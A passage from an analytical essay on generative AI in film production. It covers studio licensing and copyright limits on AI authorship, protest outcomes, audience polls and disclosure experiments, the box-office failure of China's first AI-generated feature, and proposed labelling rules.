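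No single person could grant that demand, so a withdrawal can't be used to judge whether the campaign worked. Any effect would appear in new laws, court settlements or licensing deals, all of which could have other causes. A studio could also support the statement without giving up its own uses of AI, because studios own large libraries and want AI companies to pay for them too. A licensing deal between a studio and an AI company would satisfy the demand for permission, but the 2026 union contracts show that the people who made the films might receive none of the money.

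### Deals and tools changed by business and law

Disney already had such a license with OpenAI when the campaign began. It covered more than 200 characters, and Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in the company. The WGA condemned the deal, but the deal ended only when OpenAI closed Sora in March. Bob Iger, Disney's chief executive when it signed, told Deadline that the deal was not moving forward.

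The A.V. Club mentions rumors that OpenAI was short of computing power, and speculates that Disney looked at the app and disliked it. Neither explanation involves the union. Disney remained free to sign a similar deal with another company, and it was advertising AI jobs that summer.

ByteDance added safeguards to Seedance 2.0 because the studios and their trade body, the Motion Picture Association, sent it letters threatening legal action over a clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt.

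American law makes such letters a much greater financial threat to a company than a fan's threat to cancel a subscription. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company willfully infringes, and the owner doesn't have to prove any lost sales. A company that willfully infringed 1,000 of a studio's registered works could owe up to $150 million.

The studios were protecting their intellectual property, though, which only partly protects their workers' jobs. A filter that blocks Spider-Man still lets a user generate a stunt scene with an original hero and no stunt performers. Copyright doesn't protect an actor's face either, so Cruise and Pitt would have to rely on other laws.

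### Why copyright makes studios cautious

The American copyright rule that only a human can be an author also limits what studios can safely generate with AI. A federal appeals court confirmed the rule in March 2025, in a case about a picture that a computer scientist said his software had made on its own. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision a year later.

Films usually mix human and machine work, and the US Copyright Office treats the parts separately. In 2023 it ruled on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova, who wrote the text and used the AI program Midjourney to generate the pictures. The office protected the text and the selection and arrangement of the pictures, but not the pictures themselves. In a January 2025 report, it said that a prompt alone does not normally give a person enough control over the output to be its author. People can still own what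 they add, for instance by editing the output substantially or by supplying a drawing that remains recognizable in it.

For a studio, the cost of the rule depends on what it generates:

- **A stormy sea behind two actors.** The studio still owns the script, the filmed performances and the edited film. Somebody else might be free to copy the sea, which would hardly matter.
- **A cartoon hero designed by prompt.** A rival might be able to copy the design and sell toys of it. Studios earn money from successful characters for decades, so this could cost far more than an artist's fee.
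- **A cartoon hero that an artist draws and AI animates.** The artist's design is protected, and the studio can own it. BuzzFeed's promise that people would do the creative work on *Cupcake & Friends* therefore made legal sense as well as being good publicity.

Hiding the use of AI is also risky, because anyone who registers a work for copyright must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. If a studio knowingly omitted it and later sued someone for infringement, the defendant could try to have the registration invalidated.

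Copyright thus encourages studios to generate scenery and effects rather than scripts and leading characters, much as the union contracts do. A studio that hires a writer instead of filming a chatbot's screenplay may be following its lawyers' advice as much as responding to the strikes. Studios' caution about copyright could fade sooner than the contract rules. The Copyright Office said its view of prompts might change if tools gave people more control, whereas the unions' terms are fixed until 2030.

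### When pressure works

When people protested a project, the outcome depended mostly on how much the person who could stop it needed them.

| Decision | Who could change it | What they risked by going ahead | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making *Punky Duck* | Gutierrez | His standing with other artists and, he feared, his family's safety | He withdrew, but Amazon's program continued |
| Using *Chikn Nuggit* in an AI project | BuzzFeed | The creator of a running show | BuzzFeed left the show out, according to its creator |
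| Making *Cupcake & Friends* | BuzzFeed and Amazon | Some goodwill, since the creator had already left | The series went ahead |
| Signing Tilly Norwood | Talent agencies | Their human clients | Two agencies refused, but Particle6 planned a film |
| Hosting *The Last Screenwriter* | The cinema | Its regular customers | It canceled, and the film went online |
| Keeping Google's investment | A24 | Some fans' goodwill | The deal continued |

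The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only six cases, and knowing the outcome can bias judgments of what each person risked. If A24 had canceled its deal, its dependence on loyal fans would have seemed the obvious reason. Scorsese fits only if we assume he needed his critics less than Gutierrez did.

When protests succeeded, they usually stopped one person or company from taking part but didn't stop the larger project. Amazon could find another creator, and Luisi could find another way to show his film. To end Amazon's program, protesters would have had to make Amazon itself back down, and it had two other series and a cloud business to promote.

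The cases are also unrepresentative because they come from the news. Reporters cover outcries and dramatic reversals, but rarely AI projects that nobody noticed or that executives quietly dropped. Suppose studios plan 100 AI projects, 10 cause an outcry, and the studios abandon four of those. News readers would see protesters win four times out of 10, although they had stopped only 4% of all the projects. But if executives had also shelved 16 others to avoid an outcry, then protests, or the fear of them, would have stopped 20%.

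A list of public disputes seems to miss most of the AI projects that went ahead, since very few of the roughly 300 titles Netflix counted as using AI caused one. It also misses projects that were stopped privately, and their number is harder to estimate. After *Punky Duck*, other animators may have turned down offers from Amazon without telling anyone, and a studio that dropped an AI project because of protests would have good reason to blame the budget.

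A better method would be to list AI projects when studios announce them and follow every one. Amazon's announcement in May is a very small example, and protest removed one of its three series within two days. Even a longer list would miss projects that studios abandon before announcing them, and only the studios' development records could reveal those.

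## What audiences say and do about AI in film

Viewers could hurt a studio more than any union or angry director, because the studio depends on their money. How many would have to stay away to cancel out the savings from AI depends on how large those savings are. Suppose a hypothetical film costs $50 million and brings the studio $60 million. If AI cuts the cost by 5%, about the most that the trials described to McKinsey would imply for a whole production, the studio saves $2.5 million, and a fall in revenue of just over 4% would cancel that out. If AI cuts the cost by 70%, as Jon Erwin claims it can, the studio saves $35 million, and more than half the audience would have to stay away to cancel that out.

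For an ordinary film, then, one viewer in 20 acting on a dislike of AI would be enough, and many more than that say they dislike it.

### What people tell pollsters

The most detailed results by task come from YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025). YouGov asked 1,106 American adults from its online panel whether it was acceptable for filmmakers to use AI in each of 15 ways. It interviewed them on October 2–5, 2025, soon after the uproar over Tilly Norwood, which may have hardened opinions about AI actors.

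| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable, ages 18–29 | Acceptable, ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual effects | 61% | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Dubbing into other languages | 52% | 27% | 44% | 58% |
| Editing footage | 45% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| De-aging an actor | 38% | 40% | 46% | 31% |
| All visuals and sound, from a human-written script | 33% | 42% | 23% | 45% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% | 19% | 25% |
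| An AI character in a role a human would normally play | 18% | 65% | 11% | 17% |
| Replacing all actors | 11% | 75% | 7% | 8% |

The public's order of preference is close to that of the union contracts, which leave most effects work alone and restrict synthetics much more.

Answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. A third of respondents accepted a film whose visuals and sound all come from AI, but only 11% accepted replacing all the actors, even though a live-action film made entirely with AI would have no filmed actors either. Some respondents may have pictured a cartoon when asked about the fully AI-made film, but the gap also suggests that opposition grows when a question mentions the people who lose their roles.

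YouGov also asked how an AI-generated character in a live-action film would affect people's interest in watching it. Interest would fall for 53%, rise for 6% and stay the same for 26%. The share who would be less interested exceeded the share who would be more interested by 52 points among adults under 30 and 53 points among those 65 and over, but by only 32 points among those aged 30 to 44. So although older people are more relaxed than the young about AI effects, they are no more interested in watching an AI character.

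The data company Luminate found a similar order in *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026). More people were comfortable than uncomfortable with AI in sound effects (by 11 points), visual effects (10), animation (7) and dubbing (2), but discomfort was more common for most other uses. Interest in AI-written films and series fell in every generation between May and November 2025, even as people became more familiar with AI. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had also become less positive about AI in general, young adults most of all.

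Teenagers may be an exception. In *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026), Luminate reports that people aged 13 to 17 were more often attracted than put off by AI-assisted work in every medium it asked about. For AI-scripted films and series, those aged 18 to 24 scored 58 points lower than the younger group. That gap is surprisingly large for people a few years apart, so a studio would be wise to wait until another pollster finds the same result before planning around it.

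It's less clear whether dislike would keep people away. In an early 2026 survey by the National Research Group and TheWrap, 56% of consumers said AI actors would never be as good as human ones. But when asked how AI would affect their interest in different kinds of entertainment, the largest group tended to say it would make no difference. YouGov asked about an AI character, one of the least popular uses, so both results could be right.

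### The same work with a different label

Polls ask people to imagine an AI film, but experiments can test how they react to an actual work. Researchers typically give everyone the same work, tell a random half that AI made it, and compare the ratings, so any difference beyond chance is due to what people were told.

In *The reel deal?*, the study closest to film decisions, Crosby and McKenzie (2025) showed 500 Americans film pitches written by AI, each with a synopsis, director, cast, genre, rating and running time. The half who knew that AI had written the pitches expected to enjoy the films about as much as the other half, and were about as likely to watch them in a cinema, as a rental or on a streaming service. But participants judged only ideas, as Crosby and McKenzie point out in *Generative AI use won’t stop films from winning an Oscar*, and could assume that human directors and actors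 would make the films. The result is encouraging for studios that use AI in development, but it is little evidence of how audiences would respond to a synthetic actor in a lead role.

The largest body of evidence concerns text. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated short pieces of creative writing. Learning that AI had written or helped write a piece lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. Readers thought the labeled work was less authentic.

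Those experiments ended in June 2024. In the newer *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words and found no reliable effect of the label on enjoyment or willingness to recommend it. Opinion may have softened, but a sample of that size could also easily miss an effect of 6%.

The penalty was larger for still images. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people each rated 28 pictures with randomly assigned labels. They scored pictures labeled as AI-made about half a standard deviation lower (d = 0.51), and the gap was largest for how expensive the picture seemed.

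An experiment on music suggests that the penalty for AI may partly be a bonus for human work. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) compared three groups totaling 178 listeners. Average liking was 2.87 when listeners thought AI had composed the music, 2.89 when they had no information, and 3.15 when the music was labeled a soundtrack. The AI label therefore made almost no difference compared with no information, while the soundtrack label raised liking. If films work the same way, a studio loses little by admitting it used AI, but it gives up the extra liking audiences would have had for a film made by people.

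Films make their money from what audiences pay, however, not from how they rate them. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans read part of a short story by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Half believed that the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and half knew that AI had. The researchers stopped the story midway and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to see the ending. Some readers then had to do what they had offered.

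Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower than those who didn't. But the two groups offered almost the same amount of money, differing by 0.2 cents on an average of about 18, and were willing to do about the same amount of typing. Even among the 36.6% who said they would pay more, or would have paid more, for a human's story, the two groups did not differ significantly.

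This study is the best evidence that stated dislike of AI may not reduce demand, but it involved only pennies, and the readers were already halfway through the text. A person choosing a film pays before seeing any of it, and may never start one with an AI label. Abel and Johnson also note that participants decided in private. Someone choosing a film with friends might care more about how the choice looks.

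There is some evidence from music that people can enjoy AI work but be embarrassed to recommend it. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) reports that 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music, but within 60 seconds of listening they rated the same AI song as highly with an AI label as with a human one. Even those who enjoyed it were 15–25% less willing to endorse it. Cinema films depend heavily on recommendations, so this embarrassment could reduce a film's earnings even if nobody disliked it.

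Experiments on AI labels in video have produced conflicting results. Participants in *From AI labels to trust* found labeled clips less authentic but were no less willing to share them. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a Chinese study in which 479 people saw a screenshot of a product video. The AI label lowered their opinion of the video's quality but raised their interest in engaging with it, possibly because of the novelty. Reality Bending Lab has designed a test closer to cinema, using silent clips made by human filmmakers and labeled as either human-made or AI-generated. But the clips last only a few seconds, so watching them is still very different from paying to watch a two-hour film.

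### A flop in Chinese cinemas

In October 2026, the science fiction thriller *Sanxingdui: Future Past* became China's first fully AI-generated feature to get a theatrical release. Bona Film Group made it for $1.5 million, and it had taken about $180,000 by the end of its opening weekend, according to *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026).

The film had more than 10,000 screenings in that time, according to *China's First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days* (Lang, 2026). It earned less than $18 per screening, the price of a handful of tickets. Earnings fell by at least 60% in the second weekend, and the most optimistic forecasts put the final total at about $460,000, less than a third of the budget.

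Viewers stayed away, but not necessarily because of AI. A low-budget science fiction film without stars might have done badly anyway. Reviews, advertising, the time of year and competing films also affect ticket sales, and nobody released the same film without AI for comparison. Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that the public was highly skeptical of AI in major features. But he also doubted people would go to an AI film unless it matched the quality of *Avatar* or *Nezha 2*, which is as much an objection to poor quality as to AI.

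A small budget alone doesn't explain the failure either. Loynds (2026), in *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster*, contrasts that movie with an animated film that cost $200 and became a hit in China.

Micro-dramas also give some reason to doubt that Chinese audiences refuse AI. Ganglani reports that more than 95% of the roughly 120,000 micro-dramas released in the first quarter of 2026 were AI-generated, compared with almost none a year earlier. These figures don't measure viewership, and a series that costs as little as $3,000 can survive on a tiny audience. Still, producers would be unlikely to make so many if nobody watched.

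Bona has another AI feature in production and a third project in development, according to Lang. Its chief operating officer called *Sanxingdui* an important experiment. A company that mainly wants to learn the method can accept one flop, so even very low attendance doesn't immediately stop it from making more AI films.

By contrast, the American film *The Brutalist* cost about $10 million and grossed about $50 million worldwide, most of it after the dispute over the use of AI to correct its actors' accents. These figures are also inconclusive, because excellent reviews and ten Oscar nominations could have hidden a considerable loss of viewers who objected to AI.

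A boycott would be even harder to see on a streaming service. Subscribers pay for a whole catalog, so skipping one AI series doesn't reduce the company's revenue unless they cancel, and people who cancel often have several reasons. BuzzFeed's fans said they would stop watching over *Chikn Nuggit*, but the company gave in before anyone could find out how many meant it. Netflix's revenue was still growing just before it revealed how many of its titles had used AI, but subscribers didn't yet know this, so the growth doesn't show whether they minded.

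Netflix could largely settle whether disclosing AI use changes what viewers do. It already shows different subscribers different artwork for the same title. It could add a line about AI to a film's description for a random half of subscribers, then compare how many people in each group start the film, finish it and keep their subscriptions. The film, its reviews and its advertising would be the same for both groups, so any difference would be due to the added line.

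### What viewers don't know

Viewers can react only to AI they know about. In the simplest case,

share of audience lost = share who know about the AI × share of those who stay away.

If half of a film's potential audience would avoid it because of AI but only 5% of them ever hear about the AI, the film loses 2.5% of its audience. In the invented example at the start, the studio would still come out ahead, even with a saving of only 5%. If disclosure made everyone aware of the AI, the film would lose half its audience and the studio would lose a great deal of money.

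Few viewers can reliably spot AI video by eye. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 41% thought they could tell if a live-action film included an AI character, but only 35% of respondents to YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) said they could always or usually tell an AI video from a video of a real person. Runway tested people's actual accuracy on real and generated clips. They did best on clips showing faces, hands or human actions, with 58–65% correct, according to TechRadar's *Most people now can't separate AI videos from reality*. Random guessing would get 50%, so if participants guessed whenever they were unsure, they truly recognized only 16–30% of these clips. Runway sells the software and benefits from such a result, but the effects in a finished film are often harder to spot than a generated face.

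*Everything Everywhere All at Once* used Runway's software to separate figures from their backgrounds and largely escaped criticism for it. The Duke Sanford School of Public Policy suggests that the timing helped, because the film came out months before ChatGPT. Filmmakers are now more careful about what they admit. Ben Affleck directed the Netflix thriller *Animals*, released in October 2026. He said he had used AI for "lots of things" in the film but was hesitant to name them, because films are meant to "foster the illusion of reality".

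An economic model of online creators explains why silence can be the profitable choice. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), viewers value a labeled work at only a fraction, *f*, of its quality. If a creator hides the AI and the platform exposes it, viewers apply a further discount, *k*, for the deceit. With a chance *p* of exposure, a simple version of the choice is to disclose only if

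f > (1 − p) + p × k × f.

Suppose a film caught hiding its use of AI keeps only half the value it would have had if labeled. If viewers discount labeled AI work by 10%, a studio does better by disclosing once the chance of exposure passes 18%. If the discount is 50%, that threshold rises to 67%. Protests that make viewers dislike AI more can therefore give studios more reason to hide it, unless they also make exposure more likely.

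### Labels for films

Supporters of labels can argue that viewers cannot act on their preferences without them. A label would let the 53% who say an AI character puts them off avoid films that have one, and would show studios whether they actually do. It could also help films that use AI in ways people accept. Hub Entertainment Research surveyed 2,500 Americans in November 2025 and found that acceptance depended heavily on how AI was used and how openly, according to Advanced Television's *Survey* (2026). The National Research Group also expected studios that clearly explain their use of AI to have an advantage.

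The case against labels is that they change how people judge a work but give no information about its quality. Readers in the 16 text experiments enjoyed identical writing less once they knew about the AI, and Michigan Ross warns that mandatory disclosure could spread that bias. A plain "made with AI" notice would also not distinguish a film with a few corrected vowels from one with a synthetic cast. If it covered every AI storyboard and cleaned-up shot, it would soon appear on so many titles that viewers would stop noticing it.

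A label that named the task would meet the second objection, though not the first. "AI-generated extras" is much more informative than "AI". But the studio would need accurate reports from every freelancer and outside effects company, and viewers could not check those reports.

Filmmakers who avoid AI can advertise the fact without waiting for a law. The credits of *Pluribus*, an Apple TV series from 2025, state that humans made it. If the music experiment is a guide, such a notice might help a film more than an AI label hurts its rivals.

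Some disclosure rules already exist, including in China, but the American rules closest to a film label do not extend to films. New York's law on synthetic performers covers advertisements. California's AI Transparency Act is aimed at companies that provide large AI systems, and it exempts services that offer only professionally made films, television and games.

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing Hollywood has to a rule on disclosing AI. Its transparency duties, due to apply from August 2026, cover AI images, sound or video that people could mistake for real people, places or events. But for clearly artistic or fictional works, the company only has to disclose that such material exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the viewer's enjoyment. A line in the closing credits might be enough, and most viewers wouldn't see it until after they had paid, if they saw it at all.
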